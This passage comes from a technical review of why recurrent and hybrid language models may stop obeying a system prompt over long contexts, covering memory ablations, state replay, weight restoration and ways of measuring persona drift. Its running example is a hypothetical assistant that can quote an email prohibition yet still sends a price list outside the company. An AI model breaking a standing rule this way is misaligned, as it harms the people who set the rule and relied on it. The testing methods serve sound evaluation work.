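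The 256,000-token result is also close to a best case. The filler repeats, so a longer text contains hardly any more information, which is why Chen and colleagues expected exponential growth. A day of contracts and mail would fill the state much faster. Chen and colleagues also used passkey scores to choose among training checkpoints, and noticed that checkpoints with very similar losses could score very differently. Anyone vetting a model should therefore test the exact version they plan to use.

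Qwen3.5-9B's recurrent state is about as large as that of the 370M Mamba-2. If the linear law applied to it, training on texts longer than about 61,000 tokens would have taught it to forget, and an early system prompt would more likely fade than be lost to interference. This is only a guess, because Chen and colleagues exclude Gated DeltaNet from the scope of their work.

### Other explanations for the failure

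*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) argues that the states in long texts are unfamiliar to the model rather than too full. During training on short texts, a model always starts from an empty state and sees only the states that those texts produce.

Researchers measured the influence of a text's beginning by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without it. When a Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters read text four times as long as its training sequences, removing the earliest tokens changed its predictions a great deal, even though such distant tokens should hardly matter in ordinary text.

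To fix this, they trained the models a little more, starting each text from the final state of an unrelated one. After 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000. The repaired Mamba-2 they examined had larger numbers in its state than before at almost every position, which is evidence against the idea that large values are themselves the problem.

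On this account, an early system prompt could have too much influence rather than too little. But if removing the prompt changes the output, that might be only because the state is garbled, not because the model was using the prompt correctly. The remedy might also teach the model to ignore old content it needs, such as a system prompt, because it trains the model on leftovers from unrelated texts, which are best ignored. However, the repaired models got better at finding passkeys, so they had not simply stopped using distant text.

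Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give the official Mamba-2 models' training length as 2,048 tokens, not 8,000. If they are right, the models in *Stuffed Mamba* failed at between four and eight times their training length. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* found a similar limit in small Mamba models that read random patches of a drawing and then reproduced it. Quality collapsed at about four times the number of patches used in training, regardless of the size of the state. The study therefore did not confirm Chen and colleagues' explanation. But its models represented each patch with only 16 numbers, so the result casts doubt on the linear law for language models but does not refute it.

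The drawings also showed how well early content lasts. In one test, models read the part of an image containing a written character before the blank parts. The character gradually faded in a model trained on up to 1,024 patches, but hardly at all in one trained on up to 4,096. The second model was slower to update, and still showed traces of an old image after 8,192 patches of a new one. If language models behave the same way, training on longer texts would make a system prompt last longer, but also any instructions the user has since withdrawn.

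Attention-based models can do even worse beyond their training length, as Ben-Kish and colleagues also found. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compared models that write text in blocks, all trained on 1,024 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the attention-based model found 12% of the hidden facts, the hybrid 53% and the Mamba model 76%. At 16,000 tokens, the attention-based model found none and the Mamba model 22%.

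### Does it help to come first?

A system prompt comes first, so a model that recalls early text better would be more likely to retain it. Airlangga and colleagues found that Falcon Mamba 7B recalled the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle. They traced the better recall of the first items to a small set of channels with very slow decay. In these channels, more than 70% of the stored numbers had a retention product above 0.7 over the whole list. When the researchers reset these channels' memory at the first item, recall of that item fell sharply, while resetting the same number of random channels had little effect.

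This is encouraging for system prompts, but the longest lists were only about 500 tokens. Adding random tokens before the question lowered recall throughout the list, most of all for recent items. The study is less helpful on repetitive text. Airlangga and colleagues conclude that repetition makes Mamba forget faster, but they measured smaller step sizes on repetitive input, which means slower forgetting.

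Recurrent networks can remember the beginning of a sequence well. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), one trained specifically to recall lists remembered the first items almost perfectly. But Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, found no advantage for the beginning when models answered questions from documents. They gave each model ten documents, one of which contained the answer, and changed only that document's position. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when that document moved from the middle to either end.

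| Model | Moved to the start | Moved to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +5.2 | +7.5 |
| Mamba | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| Mamba-2 | −1.8 | +10.5 |

Another comparison used a hybrid and a pure Mamba-2 model of the same size, trained on the same data. The hybrid gained 1.9 points more than the pure model from moving the document to the start, but the uncertainty range included no difference.

The prompt's layout mattered more. When the question appeared both before and after the documents, a recurrent model that had shown no preference for the start gained 10.3 points there. Evidently, it helps to have the question before processing the documents. These results suggest that a recurrent model won't favor a system prompt simply because it comes first. Training on many conversations with system prompts might teach a model to retain them, but these base models had no such training.

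A system prompt is also more like the question than like the documents, because it comes first and contains instructions for handling what follows. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this order on two Mamba-2 models with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt named a person, and the model had to find that person's number in the phonebook that followed. It could ignore every other entry, so the size of its state should not have limited it. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8B model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

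To find out why, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with professions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right profession directly from the state. The probes did better when the entry had the marker, so without it the model was storing the answer poorly, not just failing to retrieve it. They then returned to the phone numbers and copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from a run with the marker into a run without it, which raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked run.

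Without the marker, the model took nearly ten layers to clearly represent an entry as the right one, and the gates reflected this only several layers later. By then, some of the most important layers had already updated their states.

This suggests that the office assistant could also fail by retaining the email rule but storing too little of the later details it applies to, such as the fact that the supplier's address is outside the company. A probe that tests only recall of the rule would miss this failure.

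### Most models have room to spare

Measurements support the earlier estimate that a short rule takes up little of the state. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small recurrent models to memorize random pairs of tokens. The models could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. The number of parameters and the arrangement of heads mattered much less. These results agree with *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* by Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), which calculates that the state Mamba needs grows in proportion to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

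Lindqvist and Orvieto used the ratio to predict that one layer with 131,072 numbers in its state could recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained a DeltaNet layer of that size on the task; DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the retention factor. The layer recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of 16,000 tokens. At the same ratio, one recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-9B could hold more than 14,000 pairs if it were trained for the task with a vocabulary of similar size.

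Ordinary training leaves much of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto showed a 4,096-token passage to a DeltaNet language model with about 340 million parameters, then had it predict the same passage again. It got about half the tokens right, roughly the same as when it hadn't seen the passage. After training on copying, it got 99.8% right with the same state size.

That training made the model much worse at predicting unseen text. A milder version, which repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave extra weight to predictions that benefited from distant context, did less harm. Recurrent models trained this way predicted repeats of rare word sequences as well as an ordinarily trained attention-based model did, when those sequences had appeared at least 512 tokens earlier.

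So if a recurrent model forgets its system prompt, the cause may be its training rather than the size of its state.

The copying tests also showed a disadvantage for early text in Gated DeltaNet, the type of layer that Qwen uses. A single layer trained on copying reproduced 85.3% of the first eighth of a 4,096-token text and 90.6% of the last eighth. With its retention factors, the stored content would take more than a billion tokens to decay by half, so decay can't explain the gap. The more likely cause is the subtraction step, which lets later writes erase earlier content stored under similar keys.

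## Finding where a hybrid model keeps its system prompt

A hybrid model can keep the email rule in its recurrent states or look it up in the attention layers' record of earlier tokens. The retention factors matter a great deal if the model relies on its recurrent states, but hardly at all if it relies on the attention record.

Researchers can find out which of a hybrid model's two memories it relies on by disrupting one and leaving the other alone. Several groups did this in 2026, some of them only to make servers faster. Most tested recall of facts, and their results suggest that the attention layers retain distant text. The one study that tested instructions found nearly the opposite, though only over short contexts.

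### Erasing one memory at a time

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrid models read a short context, then saved the attention record and the recurrent states. They then asked a question with both memories in place or with only one of them. Some contexts contained facts to look up, such as a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries. Others gave an instruction, either to answer only in a certain language (the question was in English) or to play a character such as a pirate (the question was neutral).

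Recalling facts depended entirely on attention. Qwen3.5-9B found 94% of the dictionary entries with the attention record alone and none with the recurrent states alone. Following instructions depended mostly on the recurrent states, as these scores (in percent) show.

| Model | Instruction | Both memories | Recurrent states only | Attention record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Language | 96 | 62 | 1 |
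| | Persona | 74 | 63 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Language | 99 | 83 | 8 |
| | Persona | 74 | 66 | 31 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | Language | 97 | 72 | 1 |
| | Persona | 99 | 94 | 8 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | Language | 94 | 77 | 0 |
| | Persona | 99 | 80 | 14 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Language | 96 | 41 | 25 |
| | Persona | 80 | 18 | 33 |

Of the nine hybrids tested, only Falcon-H1-7B and Falcon-H1-34B did better with the attention record alone, and only on personas. All Falcon-H1 models run attention and recurrence side by side in every block, but the 3B version showed the usual pattern, so this design alone doesn't explain the exception.

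A model with half its memory erased is in a state that never occurred in training, and it might fail for that reason alone. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined memories from two intact runs, each with its own dictionary and language instruction. Given the attention record from the first run and the recurrent states from the second, Qwen3.5-9B always gave the first run's dictionary value in the second run's language. Falcon-H1-34B did so about 71% of the time.

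They also asked each model which language it had been told to use. With only the attention record, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name 90% of the time, but almost never its name in that language. So it could report the instruction without following it.

This weakens the recall probe as a test of forgetting, because a model could pass it after losing part of its memory of the rule. An assistant that recites the email rule and then emails the supplier still has the rule somewhere, but perhaps only in its attention record. The trace in its recurrent states, which may be what made it follow the rule in the morning, could be gone.

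The recurrent states also seem to keep the gist of a text better than its details. With only its recurrent states, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly said 89% of the time that a list included a missing word related to the others, such as "sleep" for a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream". It made this mistake 1% of the time for unrelated words. A simple ban might survive as gist, but a rule with exceptions, such as "no outside email except to our auditors", might lose the exceptions first, although nobody has tested this.

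There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to the email rule. The contexts were short, so they don't show what the recurrent states hold after 100,000 tokens. The instructions also applied to every word of the answer, whereas the email rule applies to one kind of action that may come up once a day. A tendency to write French is easier to imagine as a persistent setting in the recurrent states than a condition on who may receive a message. (The instructions were also in the user's turn rather than in a system prompt, and models may treat the two differently.)

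### How recurrent layers direct the lookup

The model ignored the language instruction even though the attention record held it. Work by Zeng and colleagues on looking up facts suggests a reason. They found that the recurrent layers just beneath an attention layer largely determine the query that layer uses to search its record.

Each prompt in the dictionary task described earlier held eight pairs. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer first appeared at the fifth attention layer. When the network was cut off before that layer, it did no better than guessing.

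They then switched off groups of recurrent layers. Without the first group, accuracy fell from 100% to 1%. A fixed linear map applied to each token separately could replace that group with no loss of accuracy, so its contribution to this task was simple. Switching off the three recurrent layers just before the fifth attention layer cut the share of that attention layer's weight on the right entry from 83% to 6%, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers compensated. Smaller models were less able to compensate, and the same operation cut accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in a Granite hybrid with a billion parameters.

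Removing a component can hide what it does if other components compensate, so Zeng and colleagues also copied outputs from one prompt to another. Each pair of prompts had the same dictionary but asked about different words. When the researchers copied the output of those three recurrent layers at the last token of one prompt into the other, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of pairs. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers never had this effect.

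They repeated the experiment with the recurrent states. They ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the three layers' states from one prompt to the other, and let the model process the final token normally. Again, 99% of answers switched. The recurrent states therefore held a record of what the question was about, and the layers used it to build the query.

A further check tested queries and keys separately. The attention layer gave the right entry the most weight in only about half of the prompts when its query was computed without the three recurrent layers, but in all of them when its keys were computed that way instead.

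The mechanism exists in more than one model design. A 7-billion-parameter Granite hybrid answered 94% of questions correctly when the three layers from Qwen3.5-9B replaced its corresponding layers, with linear maps translating between the two models' internal representations. Without the replacement, it answered none correctly. In larger Qwen models, the mechanism is spread across several recurrent groups. Transplanting one group wasn't enough in Qwen3.5-27B, but transplanting them together redirected 98% of answers.

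These prompts were very short, and each question named the word to look up. The supplier's message gives the model no such cue for the email rule.

The experiments on language instructions fit this account. With only the attention record, models could often find the instruction when the question was about it, but they didn't apply it when the question was about something else. Training could still overcome this, because an attention layer has many heads, and training on conversations with system prompts might lead some of them to check the system prompt at every token, whatever the latest message is about.

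### Rebuilding the recurrent states from recent text

Some of the best evidence about how far back the recurrent states need to reach comes from a method for saving computation on servers. When many requests begin with the same text, a server can process that text once and reuse the stored result. The server can cut an attention record at any token, but it can't wind a recurrent state back to an earlier point, so it stores snapshots of the state. For Qwen3.5-4B, each snapshot takes about 1,500 times as much space as the attention entries for one token.

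Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, avoid most snapshots with a system called SuffixReplay. It keeps the whole attention record but rebuilds the recurrent states from recent text only:

1. While the model reads the text, the system saves the vectors entering each group of recurrent layers. To save space, it keeps them for only the last four tokens of every 64.
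2. When a new request branches off from some point in the text, the system starts with empty recurrent states and feeds in the most recent saved vectors.
3. The model then processes the new request with the rebuilt states and the original attention record.

The replay budget is the number of saved positions used. Since the system saves four positions in every 64, a budget of 128 covers 2,048 tokens and a budget of 512 covers 8,192. Liu and colleagues used LongBench (mainly questions about documents) and RULER (mainly synthetic retrieval tests) to compare the results with those of the same models after normal processing.

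| Model | Saved positions | Span in tokens | Quality kept, LongBench | Quality kept, RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 128 | 2,048 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 128 | 2,048 | 99.1% | 100% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 128 | 2,048 | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 512 | 8,192 | 95.9% | 91.4% |

The 27B Qwen model needed even less. With 16 saved positions, spanning 256 tokens, it kept 99% of its quality on both benchmarks. It lost nothing on a task that required following a chain of variable assignments through 128,000 tokens. The model could do this task without whatever its recurrent states normally retain from the first 127,000 or so tokens.

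OLMo-Hybrid-7B depended much more on older content. On the variable task at 16,000 tokens, it kept 39% of its quality with 16 saved positions and 92% with 512. It has the same layout as Qwen3.5-4B, with 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and eight attention layers, so a tester can't tell from the layer counts how much a hybrid relies on its recurrent states. The OLMo result at 512 is also weak evidence about short prompts, because a span of 8,192 tokens covers most or all of an 8,000-token text.

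The experiment doesn't show that Qwen's recurrent states hold nothing important from far back, because the model computed the saved vectors while reading the whole text normally. Except in the first group of layers, each vector had already passed through attention layers that had access to the beginning of the text, and through recurrent layers whose states still held whatever they had kept from it. If the model had been carrying an instruction forward, the saved vectors could contain traces of it, and replaying them would put the instruction back into the rebuilt states. The later entries in the attention record could contain such traces too.

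The benchmarks are just as important a limitation, because none of them tests whether the model still follows a standing instruction from the start of the text. The request for facts or a summary comes after the replay, so the model processes it normally. Afendulev and colleagues found that Qwen hybrids can look up most facts with no recurrent memory of the context. One would therefore expect high scores on these benchmarks even if SuffixReplay wiped out every standing instruction.

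A related experiment avoids part of the problem with the saved vectors. In *LinearKV*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) split documents into 512-token pieces and had the model process each piece separately, so no piece contained traces of the others. They then joined the attention records, started the recurrent layers from the state left by a single piece, and reprocessed about 20% of the tokens in order. OLMo-Hybrid-7B kept up to 92% of its normal quality, and starting from a randomly chosen piece worked about as well as starting from the last one. So for questions about documents, it hardly matters which piece the initial recurrent state comes from. But the reprocessed tokens could still pick up information from elsewhere in the text, and these researchers also didn't test standing instructions.

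Direct measurements also show that early content fades from these layers. In *HLA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed one early piece of text through a trained Gated DeltaNet model. As the model read more 512-token pieces, the early piece's median contribution to the recurrent states, taken across layers and heads, fell by several orders of magnitude. A few heads that forget slowly may have kept much more, and even a weak trace can sometimes be enough for the model to use.

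*Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from training experiments that recurrent layers are good at using knowledge and very short contexts, but that recalling information from more than a few hundred tokens back requires attention. It predicts that much longer training won't change this, because recurrent layers learn such recall far more slowly. Like the other work on facts, this is about recall, and a model may be able to recall an instruction that no longer affects its behaviour.

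### When training damages the lookup

If a hybrid keeps distant text mainly in its attention record, it depends on a few layers to reach that text, and training can damage those layers. Zhou and colleagues found such damage in hybrids converted from transformers. They trained the models further on worked solutions to math problems, then tested how well the models could find a sentence hidden in a long text.

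In texts of 256,000 tokens, HypeNet-9B found the sentence 67.2% of the time before the training and 9.4% of the time afterward. On a harder version of the task, its score fell from 52.0% to 22.8%. It still scored 100% on the easiest version, so testing only that version would have missed the decline.

Their explanation concerns which parts of an attention layer learn from such training. In a worked solution, each step depends mostly on the steps just before it. Let $g(\tau)$ be the average size of the training signal on the attention score between two tokens that are $\tau$ tokens apart. Zhou and colleagues argue that

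$$g(\tau)\le C\,e^{-\tau/W}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $W$ is a distance that depends on how quickly the steps of the reasoning become unrelated. The weights that form queries and keys determine where a layer looks, and they would learn almost entirely from nearby pairs of tokens. Repeated updates of this kind push the layer toward nearby text. The weights that form values determine what the layer passes on from the place it looks at, and they receive a useful signal at any distance.

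The measurements support this better than the proof does. In HypeNet-2B, the training signal fell roughly exponentially with distance. But the theorem is about the signal's average size, while the proof bounds its average after positive and negative values partly cancel, which can be much smaller. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound applies to ordinary training text, so it can't by itself explain why reasoning data is especially harmful.

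A comparison with other training data is more persuasive. Ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised HypeNet-9B's score on the harder task from 52.0% to 86.8% instead of causing the same damage.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to repair the damage with a method they call QK-Restore. They replaced the query and key weights of the attention layers with those from before the reasoning training and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the percentage of hidden sentences found at each stage.

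| Model and task | Before training | After training | After restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-9B, 256,000 tokens | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| HypeNet-9B, harder task, 256,000 tokens | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
| HypeNet-2B, harder task, 128,000 tokens | 30.4 | 7.6 | 30.8 |

The models kept most of what they had learned after the repair. Training had raised HypeNet-9B's score on a standard mathematics test from 17.6% to 39.8%, and the repair lowered it only to 37.6%. But the repair recovered less than a fifth of the loss in the first row, so either other weights must have contributed or the restored weights no longer fitted the rest of the model. In one case, restoring the old weights removed most of a gain from training. HypeNet-5B's score on the harder task had risen from 75.2% to 91.4% after training on a different set of worked solutions, and the repair lowered it to 79.4%.

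A tester can use the same procedure when a developer has released a model both before and after its reasoning training. If only the later version breaks the email rule late in a long context, the architecture can't be the whole explanation, because both versions share it. If restoring the query and key weights makes the model follow the rule again, the fault was probably in the attention lookup. If it improves fact retrieval but not compliance, the recurrent states are the more likely cause. These predictions are untested, since Zhou and colleagues measured only retrieval. They also studied only converted hybrids, and models trained as hybrids from the start, such as Qwen3.5, may be less fragile.

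### Where the email rule probably is

Taken alone, the studies of factual recall suggest that a hybrid model retains its system prompt over a long text mainly through its few attention layers. The recurrent states lose early content, and Qwen models can answer questions about 128,000-token texts when their recurrent states are rebuilt from a small part of the text.

This inference is probably right about the wording of the prompt, but the work of Afendulev and colleagues makes it doubtful for the prompt's effect on behaviour. More likely, the attention record keeps the wording available, while the rule's effect on behaviour depends largely on the recurrent states, where it can fade. This is also an inference, because nobody has repeated their experiment over long contexts. If it is correct, a typical failure would be an assistant that can quote the email rule at the end of the day but sends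 the price list anyway.

A hybrid might avoid this failure if a few heads with very slow decay held the rule all day, or if the model kept renewing it. To renew it, an attention layer could read the rule from its record at each token and pass it to the recurrent layers above, which would store it again. The short-context experiments offer little support for renewal. With the recurrent states erased, the attention layers still had access to the language instruction throughout the question, but most models answered in the wrong language. Those questions were short, though, and renewal could work better over thousands of tokens in a model whose memory is intact.

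Either way, a standing rule is probably harder to fetch from the attention record than a fact that someone asks for. Good scores on tests with hidden sentences are therefore weak evidence that a hybrid will keep obeying its system prompt. (How often Qwen and Nemotron hybrids actually obey prohibitions in long contexts is covered in the section on prohibitions.)

### Replaying recent text while testing an instruction

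A tester could answer much of this question with SuffixReplay's procedure by scoring compliance instead of facts. The tester would run the assistant's whole day twice, once with the email rule at the start and once with a harmless sentence of the same token length in its place. The model would then process the supplier's request at the end, using the attention record from the run with the rule and one of three recurrent states.

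| Recurrent states | What they can contain of the rule |
|---|---|
| From the run with the rule | The original trace and any renewed ones |
| Rebuilt from recent inputs in that run | Renewed traces only |
| From the run without the rule | Nothing |

The saved inputs may contain traces of the rule that the model carried forward. This is a flaw in the SuffixReplay experiment, but it is useful in this design because comparing the second row with the third shows whether those traces affect behaviour. Comparing the first row with the second shows how much the original trace still affects behaviour.

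In an invented example, the assistant might withhold the price list in 95% of trials with the full recurrent states, 60% with the rebuilt ones and 55% with states that never contained the rule. Most of the recurrent layers' contribution would then come from the original trace, and the rule would be at risk from decay. If all three figures were close to 95%, the attention record would be enough on its own, and the tester could worry less about retention factors.

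The attention record needs a similar check, because entries for later tokens may also contain traces of the rule. The tester can combine the rule's own entries from the first run with all the other entries from the run without the rule. If the assistant then stops obeying, it had been relying on those later traces rather than the original sentence.

Rebuilt states also lack the rest of the older text, which could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the rule. A second instruction in the replayed part, such as a request to sign replies with certain initials, would help detect this. If the assistant ignores that instruction too, the rebuilt states aren't working properly and the result for the email rule means little. A tester doesn't need to save storage, so it is better to replay every token in the recent span than four in every 64.

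The test should be run at several lengths, for example 4,000, 16,000 and 100,000 tokens, with the same 2,048 tokens replayed each time. If the original trace fades, the gap between the full and the rebuilt states should shrink as the text gets longer. If compliance also falls when the model uses the full states, that would point to decay. If compliance falls while the gap stays wide, the original trace still has an effect, and something else, such as competing text, is a more likely cause. The test needs only one model, not the matched models required to compare architectures.

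One software problem can invalidate all of these experiments without any error message. Afendulev and colleagues found that most public implementations of hybrid layers use a restored recurrent state only when the next input is a single token. If the tester feeds in the supplier's message all at once, the software ignores the restored state and starts from zero, so the recurrent states appear to hold nothing.

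To check for this, they ran the same question with the restored state and with an empty one, and compared the model's raw scores for the next token. In one model the largest difference was exactly zero, which meant the state had never reached the model. When they fed in the question one token at a time, the difference was 12.1. They recommend repeating the check for every model, using the same code and library version as the experiment.

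## Measuring persona and style drift during a conversation

Much of the research on fading instructions uses harmless ones, such as "Always reply in French." Compliance is easy to measure because every answer either follows the instruction or doesn't, whereas the email rule may matter only once a day. Drift is a measured change, over a conversation, in how well behaviour matches the original instruction. The term refers only to behaviour, so any of the causes of fading described earlier can produce drift.

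### Two chatbots and a substituted question

The basic method comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of the same model talked to each other under different system prompts. One played the user, perhaps with an instruction to respond joyfully, and opened with a stock question on a topic like celebrity culture. The other was the agent under test, with an instruction such as the one about French. Each copy sent one message per round for eight rounds.

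The researchers measured drift at a given round by replacing the user's latest message with a probe question, such as what the agent would do as a tourist in London. A short program scored the agent's answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The researchers left the answer out of the conversation so that it couldn't remind the agent of its instruction in later rounds.

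The benchmark has 100 system prompts of five kinds. They tell the model to answer multiple-choice questions in a certain way, play a character, use a fixed format, remember certain facts or speak certain languages. Most probes are neutral, but some are designed to get the model to break its instruction. For example, a model told to be joyful is asked to describe its most disappointing experience.

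Li and colleagues ran 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B, an attention-based model, followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence to the prompt still fell by about 10%.

Li and colleagues also gave the agent its partner's probe question and scored the answer against the partner's instruction. Over the rounds, the agent increasingly followed that instruction too, although it had seen only the partner's messages, not the partner's system prompt. Forgetting alone wouldn't explain this, since losing an instruction to speak French wouldn't make a model joyful. The agent seems to have picked up the behaviour from examples in the conversation, as the office assistant might after reading forty employees' emails to suppliers. But imitation may not be the whole explanation, because when they repeated the test with a partner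 that had no system prompt, they concluded that the partner's prompt was not the source of the drift.

### How much attention the system prompt gets

One simple explanation is the dilution of attention described earlier, which *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (Rivasseau, 2025) applies to system prompts. If this is right, the prompt's share of attention should fall with every new token, no matter who wrote it.

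Li and colleagues measured this share in LLaMA2-7B by adding up the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens:

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i\le|s|}\alpha_{t,i}$$

Here $|s|$ is the length of the system prompt, and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $i$. The share stayed nearly constant while the agent wrote an answer, then dropped sharply by its next answer, after the partner had spoken. If length alone diluted the share, it would also have declined steadily during the answer, so the source of the added text seems to matter as well as its length.

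They explain the drift geometrically. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose the arrows for the system prompt lie within a narrow cone. Attention mixes arrows using positive weights, so any mixture of arrows from the cone stays inside it. In a simplified model, the agent's text therefore remains close to the system prompt. The partner's text can introduce arrows from outside, which widens the cone that contains the whole conversation.

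To describe the widening, Li and colleagues compare the volume $\mu$ of the original cone $C_0$ with that of the cone $C_n$ that contains the conversation after $n$ tokens from the user:

$$\frac{\mu(C_0)}{\mu(C_n)}\lesssim\epsilon^{\,d_2-d_1}$$

The numbers $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the dimensions of the two cones, and $\epsilon$ is how far outside a cone a vector can be and still count as inside. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the partner's text adds three dimensions, the original cone is about a thousandth the size of the larger one, up to a constant factor.

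The argument makes the strong assumptions that the layers between attention steps can be left out and that each attention head maps the cone into itself. A separate result shows that random user text eventually fills the whole space, but this is guaranteed only with more than four tokens per dimension. For LLaMA2-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is about 33,000 tokens, or eight times the model's context window. The volume of a cone also isn't a share of attention, so the theory may explain the drops but doesn't predict their size.

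The measurements also don't show that falling attention caused the drift. Li and colleagues say only that the two occur together, and they measured drift in LLaMA2-chat-70B but attention in just one of the 1,024 heads of LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. Many other things change over eight rounds, including the number of examples the partner has provided. Artificially increasing attention to the system prompt did improve compliance (covered in the section on remedies), but extra emphasis might help whatever the cause of the drift.

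In a hybrid model, measuring the share of attention on the system prompt would cover only one of the model's two memories, the attention record. Afendulev and colleagues found that most hybrids stopped following a language instruction when they had this record but not their recurrent states. A hybrid could therefore keep a steady share of attention on its system prompt and still drift.

### Confusion about who is speaking

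Some of the drift in conversations between chatbots comes from how the test presents them. Chat models learn from transcripts in which a user asks and an assistant answers. When two models talk, each message should be labeled "assistant" for the model that wrote it and "user" for the model that receives it, but a shared transcript may show both models the same label.

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) tested a simple correction. One model played a client with a detailed persona, and another replied as an ordinary person. In one version, the client received a standard transcript with fixed role labels. In the other, the software relabelled every message as either the client's own or its partner's, without changing the words or their order.

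They looked for echoing, in which a model takes on its partner's role, for instance when a client starts giving advice. Across nine pairings of three models, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with standard transcripts and in none with relabelled ones. Relabelling had a smaller but fairly consistent effect on persona drift, which fell in eight of nine comparisons and showed no reliable change in the ninth.

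Forgetting an old instruction can't explain a failure that disappears when the messages' role labels change. Anyone who runs Li and colleagues' test on a recurrent model should therefore check the role labels before attributing a failure to forgetting.

### What embedding distance misses

Luo and Laban measured drift with an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Before the conversation, they asked the client about its values, its motivation and how it copes with stress. They repeated the questions during the conversation and compared the answers:

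$$\text{Drift}_t=1-\cos\big(E(A_0),E(A_t)\big)$$

$E(A_0)$ and $E(A_t)$ are the embeddings of the first answer and the answer at turn $t$. The result is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

This method works for personas that no simple program could score, but it compares the model with its own earlier answer rather than with the instruction, so a model that ignored its persona throughout would show no drift. The method would also count it as drift if a model became more faithful to its persona or if its character changed its mind for a good reason.

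Measuring drift by embedding similarity is especially risky for prohibitions. "I may email the price list to suppliers" and "I may not email the price list to suppliers" share nearly all their words and could have very similar embeddings, but a safety test needs to tell them apart. A program that checks the recipient's address would be a much better test of the email rule.

### Where conversations end up

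Models often drift in a particular direction. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They embedded every response and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the remaining differences reflected how a model talked more than the topic.

When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started in similar places but moved toward a region typical of each model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like basins, after the states that a physical system settles into. The regions still formed when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing sides, and when the researchers repeated selected debates, they returned to similar regions.

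They then paired different models and measured how far each moved toward its partner's region. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the points where models A and B end up when talking to themselves, and let $m_A$ be where A ends up when talking to B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha_{A|B}=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A pull of 0 means A did not move toward its partner, and 1 means it moved the full distance in that direction. Averaged over partners, the pull was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude tended to do. But models also moved sideways by about 0.8 of the distance between the two endpoints, so pull measures only part of the change.

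A drift score measured with only one conversation partner is hard to interpret, because a recurrent model that drifts with a strongly influential partner might not drift with another, even though its memory works the same way in both conversations.

### Drift in real coding sessions

Eight rounds of small talk poorly represent a day's work with an assistant. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 real sessions that people had recorded while working with AI agents, mostly on code. Its main comparison tested 23 models from ten organisations at 12 points in one session of 9,643 agent steps.

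At each point they copied the context, added a question to the copy, and discarded it after the model answered. The main questions were about how the model saw itself as a coder, such as what its favourite programming language was and why. With a fresh context, the model might say it has no preferences, but after reading a long coding session it might choose Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the trained assistant).

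Ding and colleagues compared each answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the difference between the average grades, averaged over the set of questions $P$:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big(\bar J_p^{\text{filler}}-\bar J_p^{\text{real}}\big)$$

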